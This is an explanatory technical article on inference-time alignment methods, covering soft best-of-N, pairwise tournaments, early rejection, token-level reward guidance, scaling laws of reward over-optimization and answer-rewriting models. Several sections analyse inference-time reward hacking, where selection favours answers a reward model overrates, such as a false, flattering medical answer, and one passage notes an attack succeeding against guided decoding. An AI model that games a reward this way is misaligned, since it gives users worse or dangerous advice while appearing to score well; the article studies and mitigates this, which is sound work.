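Best-of-*N* returns the top answer even when its lead is smaller than the reward model's likely error. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the last step with a weighted draw. The system returns answer *i* with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_j)/\lambda}}$$

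where *λ* controls how strongly the scores count. With the first set of weights above, the four answers scored 7.3, 8.0, 4.2 and 5.7, which leads to these probabilities:

| *λ* | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 30.7% | 61.8% | 1.4% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 27.3% | 29.3% | 20.1% | 23.3% |

As *λ* approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-*N*, and as *λ* grows, it approaches picking among the answers with equal probability, which is the same as taking one answer from the base model. A developer can adjust the strength of selection more finely with *λ* than by changing *N*. But the scale of the scores now matters, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing *λ* by ten.

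Soft best-of-*N* approximates the distribution with the highest average reward for a given KL divergence, which is also the target of RLHF. In this distribution, each answer's probability is proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. The gap between soft best-of-*N* and this target, measured as a KL divergence, shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, but a small *λ* requires far more samples. If scores lie between 0 and 1, 16 answers guarantee a gap of at most 0.017 when *λ* is 1, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful when *λ* is 0.1.

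At *λ* = 1, the health service's random draw from this pool would give the user the false answer C about once in 70 times. Soft selection therefore makes more sense after an accuracy filter, when the remaining answers differ mainly in style.

### Tournaments

Some judges can compare two answers but cannot score one alone. The model in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), for example, takes exactly two answers as input. A system can still choose among several answers by comparing them in pairs, as in a tournament.

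A knockout tournament compares answers in pairs, and the winners advance. Each comparison removes one answer, so *N* answers need *N* − 1 comparisons. In the running example, A might beat C, B might beat D, and B might then beat A. An all-pairs tournament compares every answer with every other and returns the one with the most wins. That takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for 4 answers, 120 for 16 and 2,016 for 64.

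*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that the all-pairs rule returns an acceptable answer if the judge is right whenever it compares an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one. Suppose the pool has at least one acceptable answer and *H* unacceptable ones. Each acceptable answer then has at least *H* wins, while an unacceptable answer can beat only other unacceptable ones, so it has at most *H* − 1. The answer with the most wins must therefore be acceptable, even if the judge is very bad at ranking the acceptable answers. A knockout also returns an acceptable answer under this condition, but it is more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes because one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

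The winner of a knockout tournament also depends on the draw when preferences go in a circle. In the earlier example, most judges prefer A to B, B to D, and D to A, so D wins the tournament if A and B meet first, while A wins if B and D meet first.

*OpenDeepThink* (2026) offers a compromise between the two formats. It compares each candidate with four others chosen at random and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results, so the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to *N*.

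A tournament can also keep the stated values separate. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) describes a knockout in which several language models compare each pair of answers, each judging a single aspect, such as logical soundness. Because such judges tend to favor an answer for its position in the prompt, each model compares the pair in both orders. If its two verdicts differ, the system picks one of the answers at random as that model's vote. A model may also abstain. The answer with more votes advances. Users can add an aspect in plain language and give it extra weight. In the experiments, this led the system to select shorter mathematics solutions or more aggressive chess moves from the same candidates.

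Guan and Du tested the tournament method with eight candidates on mathematics, chess and difficult multiple-choice questions. It did best in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, ahead of a leading single-score reward model and of taking the most common answer. The models that judged the tournament were probably much stronger than the reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the tournament format. In a fairer test, the same judges approved or rejected each answer on its own, and this also did worse than the tournament.

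*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), by contrast, found that a grader designed for mathematical proofs, which scored each proof alone, consistently chose better ones than either a knockout or an all-pairs tournament. A good scorer for the task thus seems preferable to a tournament, and it needs far fewer judgments. With eight answers and five aspects, Guan and Du's method needs 70 judgments (seven matches × five aspects × two orders), while a reward model needs eight.

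### The cost in tokens and time

If an answer has 200 tokens, best-of-16 generates 3,200 tokens to deliver one answer. This takes about 16 times as much computation as generating a single answer, plus the computation needed for the reward model to score all 16.

The delay depends on whether the hardware can write the 16 answers in parallel. If the system writes them one after another, the user waits 64 seconds. If it writes them in parallel, the user waits a little over four seconds, because the system must finish the longest answer and then score them all. The user will still notice the wait, since a chat assistant normally shows its first words almost at once, and best-of-*N* can show nothing until it has chosen an answer.

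Generating answers in parallel requires enough memory to hold all the unfinished ones. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports that practical values of *N* range from 4 to 128. Matching the best training methods may take between 1,000 and 60,000 answers, which would occupy dozens or hundreds of processors for a single question.

To save computation, the system can sample one answer at a time and return the first that reaches a set score. If a quarter of the base model's answers reach it, this takes four attempts on average, and Beirami and colleagues' formulas give a win rate of 87.5%, compared with 80% for best-of-4. The KL divergence is also higher than for best-of-4, at 1.39. Best-of-10 has about the same KL divergence and a win rate of 91%, but needs ten answers every time. For the same win rate, stopping early therefore takes less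 computation on average but shifts the answers further from the base model's.

It would also need more than ten attempts, one after another, for about 6% of questions. And because Bradley–Terry scores are not comparable across questions, a fixed threshold may be too easy to meet for some questions and out of reach for others.

### Dropping weak answers early

Sun and colleagues save computation by abandoning some answers before they are finished. Their method, Speculative Rejection, starts far more answers than the processor could complete. When memory is almost full, the reward model scores the partial answers, and the system drops a fixed share of them, starting with the lowest-scoring. The rest continue until memory fills again, and the system returns the highest-scoring finished answer at the end.

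How well Speculative Rejection works depends on how well early scores predict final ones. In one example, the researchers generated 1,000 answers to a single prompt and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every answer whose score at that point was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85% of the tokens and returned the same answer. That cutoff is known only in hindsight, so in practice the method has to use an estimate. Even so, ordinary best-of-*N* needed 16 to 32 processors to reach the rewards that Speculative Rejection achieved on one.

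Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reward models normally learn from complete answers. Early scoring suits a request for help robbing a bank account, because a refusal and a set of instructions differ from the very first words onward. It suits the antibiotics question less, because B and C open with the same words and the system might well drop B.

### Choosing block by block

A system can also apply best-of-*N* to parts of an answer. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) sample several continuations of a fixed length, keep the one with the highest score, and repeat until the answer ends. The user can start reading once the first continuation is chosen. In their experiments, the method achieved the same reward as ordinary best-of-*N* with as few as a tenth of the candidates.

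Blockwise selection needs fewer tokens because the choices multiply across blocks. Choosing among four continuations in each of four 50-token blocks generates 800 tokens, the same as best-of-4 with complete 200-token answers. But the bound on KL divergence applies once per block, so it rises from 0.64 to 2.55, about the same as for best-of-34 with complete answers. Blockwise selection therefore saves tokens but does not avoid the shift away from the base model.

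To judge the blocks, Mudgal and colleagues train a separate scorer for unfinished text. It predicts the average reward the answer would receive if the base model completed it from that point. One way to train it is to take complete answers from the base model, score them with the reward model, and fit the scorer to predict each final score from every earlier point in the text. After "Sorry to hear you're ill. Antibiotics", its score would reflect how often the base model continues with something like B or something like C.

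### Choosing token by token

The same scorer can guide the choice of every token during decoding, but this requires the base model's next-token probabilities. Early rejection and blockwise selection also act during generation. They can work without those probabilities, but they need a way to pause an answer and continue it from a chosen point. A customer who receives only finished answers can't use any of these methods.

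*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model to guide generation token by token. At each step, it takes the ten or so most likely next tokens, adds each one to the text so far, and has the reward model score the result. It then picks the token with the highest sum of the base model's score and *w* times the reward. With *w* at 1.5 and ten candidate tokens, average reward rose by 19.56% compared with always taking the most likely token. The same reward model guided the text and measured this gain, so a separate check matters more. In that check, GPT-4 rated the guided answers better or equal 64% of the time. When *w* was too large, the answers became less coherent and even the reward fell.

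For a 200-token answer, ARGS has to score 2,000 fragments, although it can reuse much of the computation from one step to the next. It also relies on the reward model's scores for text that ends mid-sentence, which was not in that model's training data.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, address both problems with a reward model that is itself a language model. It learns from ordinary preference pairs, but its score for an answer is the sum of a score for each token, so it can rate every possible next token in a single step. If *q* is the reward model's probability for a token, the new probability is proportional to

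$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

where a smaller *β* gives the reward model more influence. With one such model for each value, the system multiplies by one factor per model and adjusts the exponents to suit the user, much like the weights in the first table. Running several reward models adds to the cost. *UniARM* (2026) describes a later method, PARM, that blends the preferences inside a single reward model instead.

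Xu and colleagues timed how long four methods that guide generation with a reward model took to write 128 tokens on one processor. GenARM took 7.3 seconds and ARGS took 7.7, while two methods that generate and score longer continuations took 87 and 131. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answers to those from ARGS in 69% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

Token-level guidance can do better or worse than choosing among complete answers, depending on the scorer. GenARM did better than best-of-16 at all three base model sizes that Xu and colleagues tested, while generating only one answer. ARGS, which uses a reward model trained on complete answers, did worse than best-of-64 on all five of Lin and Zhang's tests. On one of these, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the base model scored 44.1%, ARGS 51.4% and best-of-64 52.5%. The gap between ARGS and best-of-64 is small given that ARGS writes one answer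 instead of 64. It was much larger under the attack described earlier, which succeeded 43% of the time against ARGS and 34% against best-of-64.

Training the scorer on fragments is also imperfect. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that guidance from such a scorer does not reproduce the distribution that RLHF aims for, and that computing an exact token-level equivalent is infeasible. In practice, this guidance still worked better than ARGS. Rashid (2026) concludes in a doctoral thesis that stable guidance needs reward models carefully designed for tokens, and presents a version that adds little overhead to generation.

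*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses no reward model. During training, the method stops at a random point in an answer and completes the text in two ways, once by always taking the most likely token and once by sampling. A judge then decides whether the sampled version is better. Many such judgments are used to train a small model to predict how likely the base model is to produce a preferred answer from any given point, and these predictions are used to adjust the token probabilities.

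On school mathematics problems, PITA raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 69.1% to 77.1%. A comparable method that first trained a reward model on the preferences reached only 67.2%. But another language model supplied the preferences, and on these problems a preferred answer is simply a correct one, so the result may not carry over to human judgments of tone or kindness. PITA's KL divergence was also high, at 6.15. Best-of-*N* would need well over 1,000 answers to reach that level. Sampling eight answers from the unguided Llama model and taking the most common result was more accurate than PITA, at 85.8%.

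## How many answers to compare before selection backfires

A larger pool gives best-of-*N* more good answers to choose from, but also more answers that the reward model overrates. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model's error favors it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

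### Why the top answer is usually overrated

Suppose an answer's score is its real quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is then

$$E[\text{quality} \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

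If quality and scoring error vary equally, then on average half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean comes from error. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the top-scoring answer of 4 scores 1.46 above the mean on average but is only 0.73 better than the average answer. The top-scoring answer of 64 scores 3.31 above the mean and is 1.66 better. Going from 4 answers to 64 more than doubles the overrating, but quality still rises.

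Quality falls only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers than elsewhere. Suppose the base model writes a false, flattering answer like C once in 50 attempts, and the reward model always ranks it first. Without selection, 2% of users receive such an answer. Best-of-4 raises that to 8%, best-of-16 to 28%, and best-of-64 to 73%. The share rises, even though neither model has changed, because a larger pool is more likely to contain such an answer.

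Khalaf and colleagues simulated this with 60,000 answers to one prompt. For most answers, real quality equaled the score, but among the highest-scoring ones it fell as the score rose. Even when this decline affected only the top 5%, it hurt best-of-*N*'s results. From about 50 candidates onward, a well-tuned soft best-of-*N*, the weighted random draw, achieved about 10% higher real quality than best-of-*N*.

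### How quality rises and falls with N

Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the team used to train smaller reward models. They then selected answers with a small model and scored the winners with the gold model. As *N*, the number of answers compared, grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

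The curve that fitted best-of-*N* was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where *R* is the gain in gold score over a single answer, *α* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly over-optimization pulls it back down. The team chose this formula from results up to *N* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

The peak is at *d* = *α*/2*β*. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.3, that means *d* = 1.67 and a KL divergence of 2.78, which best-of-*N* reaches at an *N* of about 43:

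| *N* | KL divergence | Gain in real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.16 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Stopping at 16 answers gives up less than 4% of the possible gain and saves almost two thirds of the computation. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little by choosing a smaller *N*.

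The coefficients depend on the reward model, so 43 is not a general recommendation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more training data improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger base models gained less from selection but reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence.

More recent work makes the role of the training data more precise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

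$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* passes log *M*, further selection adds risk without adding much benefit. Because the KL divergence of best-of-*N* is close to log *N* − 1, the useful size of the pool should grow roughly in proportion to *M*. The theory does not supply the exact number, which also depends on how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others.

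Aouad and colleagues tested how peak quality depends on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and pools of up to 8,192 answers. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. Additional labels therefore help slowly, since squaring the number of comparisons multiplies the square root of log *M* by only 1.41. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But a reward model produced the labels in both this study and the 2022 one, and human judges may make less regular mistakes.

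### The dispute over best-of-N

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-*N* is a good method even when *N* is well chosen. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a method's regret, which is how far the average quality of its answers falls short of a better model's. They write *ε* for the reward model's error, the typical gap between its score and real quality on the base model's answers (measured as root mean squared error). They also use coverage, *C*, which is how many times likelier the better model's answers are, on average, under that model than under the base model. Good answers are easier to find by sampling when *C* is low.

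If scores and quality lie between 0 and 1, the regret of best-of-*N* is at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term reflects the risk that the pool contains no good answer, and it shrinks as *N* grows. The second reflects the reward model's errors, and it grows. With *C* = 5 and *ε* = 0.01, the total is 0.25 at *N* = 25, 0.15 at *N* = 100 and 0.21 at *N* = 400. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which regret really does grow with the square root of *N*.

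Even with the best *N*, best-of-*N* can fall well short of what is possible. In the hardest cases, no method can reduce regret below about *ε*√*C*, but best-of-*N* cannot reduce it below about *ε*^(2/3). With *ε* = 0.001 and *C* close to 1, these limits are about 0.001 and 0.01. Best-of-*N* matches the general limit, up to a logarithmic factor, under "uniform" coverage, which limits the ratio for every answer, not just the average. Huang and colleagues expect the largest ratio to be far greater than the average in most cases, so this guarantee is often weak.

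Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer a weight of

$$\max\left(0, \frac{r(x,y) - \tau}{\eta}\right)$$

where *η* sets the degree of caution and the threshold *τ* makes the average weight equal to 1. Answers that score below the threshold are never returned, and above it the weight rises in a straight line, not exponentially as in soft best-of-*N*. The health service's answers scored 8.0 (B), 7.3 (A), 5.7 (D) and 4.2 (C) with its first set of weights. If those four were typical of the base model and *η* were 1, the threshold would be 5.67. The user would get B 58% of the time, A 41%, D 1% and C never, whereas soft best-of-*N* occasionally returned C.

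The system estimates the threshold from one pool of answers. It then draws a second pool, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Extra candidates only bring the results closer to the intended distribution, so the guarantee does not get worse as *N* grows. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-*N* rose and then fell as *N* increased, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall. The developer still has to choose *η*, and its ideal value depends on quantities that are usually unknown.

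Sriraman and Block could prove that a well-tuned best-of-*N* is close to optimal because they measure performance by win rate. Best-of-*N* makes no answer more than *N* times as likely as it was under the base model, so a reward model that misorders a share *ε*ₚ of the base model's answer pairs lowers the win rate by at most about *N* × *ε*ₚ.

Both theorems hold, because a win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is. Suppose selection gives 95 out of 100 users an answer that is 0.1 points better on a ten-point scale, and gives the other five a dangerous answer that is 8 points worse. The win rate is 95%, but average quality falls by about 0.3 points. Huang and colleagues' hardest cases depend on rare answers whose scores are badly wrong, which can change the average a lot while barely affecting the win rate.

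| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average real quality | Share of comparisons won |
| Reward model's error | Squared gap between score and quality | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Best-of-*N* with the best *N* | Can fall short of the best method | Optimal, apart from a logarithm |
| Best-of-*N* with a very large *N* | Gets worse | Can get worse |
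| Method that does not decay | Weights that rise in a straight line | Random choice among the top answers |

When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and average quality are equivalent measures of success, and a tuned best-of-*N* is optimal under both. Sriraman and Block also point out that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, a tuned best-of-*N* mostly either beat the cautious method or needed fewer samples. Win rate is probably enough for choosing between two harmless wordings. A health service should care more about average quality, because one dangerous answer can outweigh many small improvements.

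Sriraman and Block's remedy is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism. The system picks at random from the top 1/*M* of the pool, where *M* is now a number the developer sets. With *M* = 16, it chooses among the top 4 of 64 answers or the top 100 of 1,600, and no answer becomes more than about 16 times as likely as it was before selection, however large the pool. Sriraman and Block prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than this rule on win rate. But the developer still has to choose *M*. They also expect ordinary best-of-*N* to remain the usual method where decay at large *N* is not a concern.

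### Other remedies

Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, finds the best *N* from a sample of answers that have both a reward-model score and a trusted measure of quality. It converts each score to a percentile *u* between 0 and 1. If *q*(*u*) is the average real quality at that percentile, the expected quality of the answer best-of-*N* returns is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

HedgeTune finds the *N* at which the score on a trusted measure stops rising. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the curve has at most one turning point, which makes the search easy. The same calculation can set *λ* in soft best-of-*N*. In tests with small reward models and noisy labels, HedgeTune found the peak whenever there was one. When the reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting was no selection. The method's main drawback is that it needs the trusted measure, which the team took from a stronger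 reward model.

A single setting may also be too cautious for some questions and too bold for others. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it for each prompt according to how the scores spread near the top. If very high scores are rare, the method relies on them and behaves much like best-of-*N*. If many answers score near the maximum, it moves toward the straight-line weights of InferenceTimePessimism. The researchers report better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across a range of models. However, the spread is only indirect evidence of whether high scores are reliable, since a reward model can be wrong about a single answer that it scores far above the rest.

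Reward models can also be checked against one another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests two conservative rules with best-of-*N*: using the lowest score any model gives an answer, or lowering the average score when the models disagree. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) use a weighted sum of the scores of several reward models and the log-probabilities of several language models. They set the weights on a small sample of answers of known quality. A weight can be negative, which is useful when a model tends to assign higher values to worse answers.

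Wang and colleagues' analysis shows why the reward models should make different mistakes. Suppose each model alone picks the correct one of two answers 84% of the time. If their errors are independent, four models together are right 98% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models are right only 90% of the time, and no number of them can exceed 92%. Combining reward models trained on the same labels is therefore likely to help less than combining the same number of models with independent errors.

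Random noise can help too. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) add a particular kind of noise to every score before choosing the highest, mainly to protect the privacy of the people who supplied the preferences. This makes the choice mathematically the same as soft best-of-*N*. In their experiments on mathematics and general knowledge, accuracy collapsed at large *N* with ordinary best-of-*N* but not with the added noise.

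Nash selection compares candidates in pairs instead of giving each a single score. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) estimate for each pair how likely people are to prefer one candidate to the other. The system then assigns each candidate a probability of being returned, so that no single candidate would beat an answer drawn with those probabilities more than half the time. If one answer beats every other, the system always returns it. If preferences go in a circle by equal margins, as they might with A, B and D, it returns each a third of the time.

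In experiments on three preference datasets, Nash selection clearly outperformed the base model, and on one of them, a summarization task, it matched a model trained on preferences. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that its error stays bounded for any sufficiently large pool of answers. But the proof requires a pool of at least four times the reciprocal of the probability of the base model's least likely answer, which is more than anyone could generate for texts of ordinary length. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is. Like an all-pairs tournament, the method also takes a lot of computation for large pools.

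### Setting N in practice

No formula gives the right *N* for a new reward model, so the developer has to measure it:

1. Collect several hundred real prompts that played no part in training the reward model. Generate the largest pool the service could afford for each, perhaps 64 answers.
2. Score every answer with the reward model, and record which one it would return at *N* = 1, 4, 16 and 64.
3. Ask new judges to compare the answer returned at each *N* with the single answer, without telling them which is which. An independent measure, such as a check against medical guidelines, can replace or supplement them.
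4. Plot the reward model's win rate and the judges' win rate against *N*. Stop raising *N* when the first keeps climbing but the second levels off or falls.

The invented results below include a fifth pool size to show the decline more clearly.

| *N* | Win rate by the reward model's scores | Win rate by fresh judges | Answers with a dangerous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 1.5% |
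| 16 | 94% | 66% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 98% | 66% | 2.8% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 61% | 4.5% |

The two win rates already differ widely at *N* = 4, which is normal and no reason to stop there. The more important result is that the judges' win rate stops improving after *N* = 16. Serious errors need their own column because a win rate doesn't show them, and here there are more of them at *N* = 64 even though the judges' win rate is unchanged. This service should use *N* = 16, or 4 to save computation.

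With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% in such a test has a margin of error of about five points either way, and reducing that to two points takes about 2,400 comparisons. When the test can't distinguish between two values of *N*, the smaller is the safer choice. The service should also evaluate different kinds of question separately, since selection may improve general advice but worsen answers about drug doses. It needs to repeat the test after any change to the base model or the reward model.

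The independent measure must not share the reward model's weaknesses. A second reward model trained on the same labels might also score answer C highly, and both curves would then rise while users received worse advice.

### Visible signs of trouble

The developer can spot some warning signs in the answers before any judge compares them. One check is to compare the average length of the answers returned at *N* = 1 and *N* = 64 for the same prompts. A steady increase often means that selection has started to reward length itself. A steady decrease also deserves attention, because some newer reward models penalize long answers.

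Uniform phrasing is another sign. If 5% of single answers open with "Sorry to hear you're ill" but 60% of selected ones do, the reward model may be scoring the phrase more than what follows it. The developer can also count compliments to the user, bulleted lists, and expressions of doubt. If doubt disappears even from answers to unsettled medical questions, selection is working against one of the health service's stated values.

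None of these signs proves that quality has fallen, since a longer or warmer answer may be better. Removing a sign also may not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Smaller models in that study relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

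## Rewriting an answer after it is written

Best-of-*N* can only return an answer that the base model has already written. Suppose every candidate for the antibiotics question resembles C, which is wrong, or D, which is vague. Even with a perfect reward model, best-of-*N* would return D, and 60 more answers of the same two kinds would not help. A rewriting model takes the question and a finished answer and writes a new answer. It can keep C's sympathy, replace the false claim, and add advice that no candidate contained.

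If *μ* is the rewriting model, the probability that the user receives a particular corrected answer *y′* is

$$p'(y' \mid x) = \sum_{y} \mu(y' \mid x, y)\, p(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the base model writes answer C 90% of the time and answer D 10% of the time, and the rewriting model turns C into a good answer 80% of the time and D 60% of the time. The user then gets the good answer 78% of the time, although the base model never writes it.

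Asking a language model to reconsider its answer is often not enough to improve it. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked people and five language models to answer questions and then reconsider their answers without any new information. On multiple-choice mathematics, no model gained more than half a percentage point, while the human average rose from 83% to 88%. When the task was to guess a film review's rating, every model's error grew, by 5% to 29%, while the average human error shrank by 18%. Two newer models from the GPT-5 family showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that a model revising alone is mostly generating again, with its old answer as part of the prompt. A useful rewriting system therefore needs information the base model lacked when it answered, such as human corrections, human criticism or the scores of a reward model.

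### Learning from corrected answers

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to rewrite answers, using corrections as training data. They collected about 27,000 questions and had eight open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The training data also included answers that already met the principles and were left unchanged.

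Training had two stages. The model first practiced copying answers word for word, and then learned to produce the corrected answer *y*ᶜ from the question and the original answer *y*ᵒ by minimizing

$$L = -\log \mu(y^c \mid x, y^o)$$

This is the standard way to train a language model to imitate examples, and it needs no reward model. The imitation training improved the final results, although the team found it hard to determine the best amount.

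Because the rewriting model reads only text, the team could attach it to closed models. They tested three sizes on 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version, compared with each model's own uncorrected answers:

| Test | Average improvement, 11 models | Improvement for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in conversation | 82.5% | 27.7% |
| Dialogue summaries | 55.2% | 6.2% |
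| Harmlessness (two safety datasets) | 23.8% | 26.9% |
| Helpfulness (same two datasets) | 21.9% | 17.5% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 4.0% | −1.2% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 68.9% improvement in helpfulness, is the average of the first two rows. The gains were largest for empathy and smallest for truthfulness. Even the 13-billion-parameter version lowered GPT-4's truthfulness by 0.2%. A small model can make a larger model's answers warmer, but it probably can't add many facts to them.

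A good prompt sometimes worked better than the trained rewriting model. When the team asked GPT-4 to criticize and revise its own answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, but harmlessness rose by only 15.3%, compared with 26.9% for Aligner.

Ji and colleagues also found a way to control how much the rewriting model changes an answer. They identified a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to correcting rather than copying. Adding more or less of that direction moved the output almost linearly between an exact copy and a heavy rewrite.

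Later systems correct more selectively. *Stream Aligner* (2025) works sentence by sentence, copying each acceptable sentence and rewriting the others. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses a "router" to identify which of six kinds of harm, such as social bias or violence, an answer contains. The router then passes the answer to a corrector trained for that harm, or returns the original if it finds none. The router scored above 80% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

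The router and correctors are adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the unchanged base model that reuse its computation. This makes correction faster but, unlike Aligner, requires open weights. The training data may also encourage heavy rewriting, because each example pairs an unsafe answer with a safe answer to the same prompt, and the safe one is usually a separate answer rather than an edit of the unsafe one.

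### Separate models for criticism and revision

Aligner's corrections do not record what was wrong with the original answer. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a project at the chipmaker NVIDIA, collected written criticism as well as corrections. More than 7,000 annotators took part. Three to five of them criticized each answer in two to ten sentences, and the team kept the three criticisms that agreed most. Other annotators then edited the answer to address those points. They did not edit answers that most critics found perfect, which needed no change, or not helpful at all, which needed replacing.

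The team trained two models, both starting from Llama 3.3 70B:

1. The feedback model learned to write criticism from comments on 81,642 answers.
2. The edit model learned from 14,461 edited answers to revise an answer in line with criticism. At this stage it returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the criticism named clear faults. Human editors keep most of the original words, so copying everything had been an easy way to do well in training.
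3. To correct this, the team trained a reward model on 3,274 answers to prefer good edits to two alternatives: edits that ignored the criticism, and no edit at all. Reinforcement learning with that reward model then stopped the edit model from copying.

To answer a question, the system takes the base model's answer, generates ten criticisms, discards any that call the answer perfect, and gives up to three of the rest to the edit model. The base model in the following comparison was an NVIDIA version of Llama 3.1 70B, and language models did the judging:

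| System | Arena Hard (difficult requests) | AlpacaEval 2 (easier requests) | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |
| Base model criticizes and edits its own answer | 84.6 | 64.6 | 3,587 |
| Trained edit model without criticism | 84.5 | 67.4 | 2,534 |
| Trained feedback and edit models | 87.0 | 62.8 | 2,614 |

Editing helped on easy requests even without criticism. On difficult requests, only the full system scored higher than the original answers, and its two-point lead was close to the margin of error. The gain was much clearer with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B as the base model, from 62.4 to 74.8.

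Rewriting also combines well with selection. Choosing the best of 16 answers scored 88.5 on Arena Hard. Editing eight first answers, using about 16 useful criticisms for each, and then choosing the best edit scored 91.0 with about the same number of generated tokens. Using a better model to make the final choice raised the score to 92.7. Wang and colleagues estimate that the user waits about twice as long as for a single answer, since the stages can process many candidates in parallel.

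In a smaller comparison of the scaled-up system with the base model, people preferred the edited answer in 16 of 44 valid cases and the original in 7, and found the two about equal in 21. The win rate was 60%, counting ties as half a win, but chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 about 9% of the time. The annotators' most common reasons for their preferences were better factuality, coherence and conciseness.

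### Turning scores into criticism

A developer who already has a reward model can get criticism without hiring critics. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, have the base model explain the reward model's scores to itself. No model needs further training:

1. The base model writes five answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The base model reads the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and explains in writing why one is better.
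3. It turns this explanation into instructions for improvement.
4. It follows the instructions to write five new answers, which the reward model scores.
5. The process repeats from step 2, using the best and worst of all the answers so far. After two rounds, the system returns the highest-scoring of the 15.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to find water in the desert. According to the comparison, the low-scoring answer oversimplifies, while the other is better because it describes several methods. The instructions are then to add more examples and the limits of each method.

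The team tested the procedure on two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, one trained only on example answers and one that Meta had also trained on preferences:

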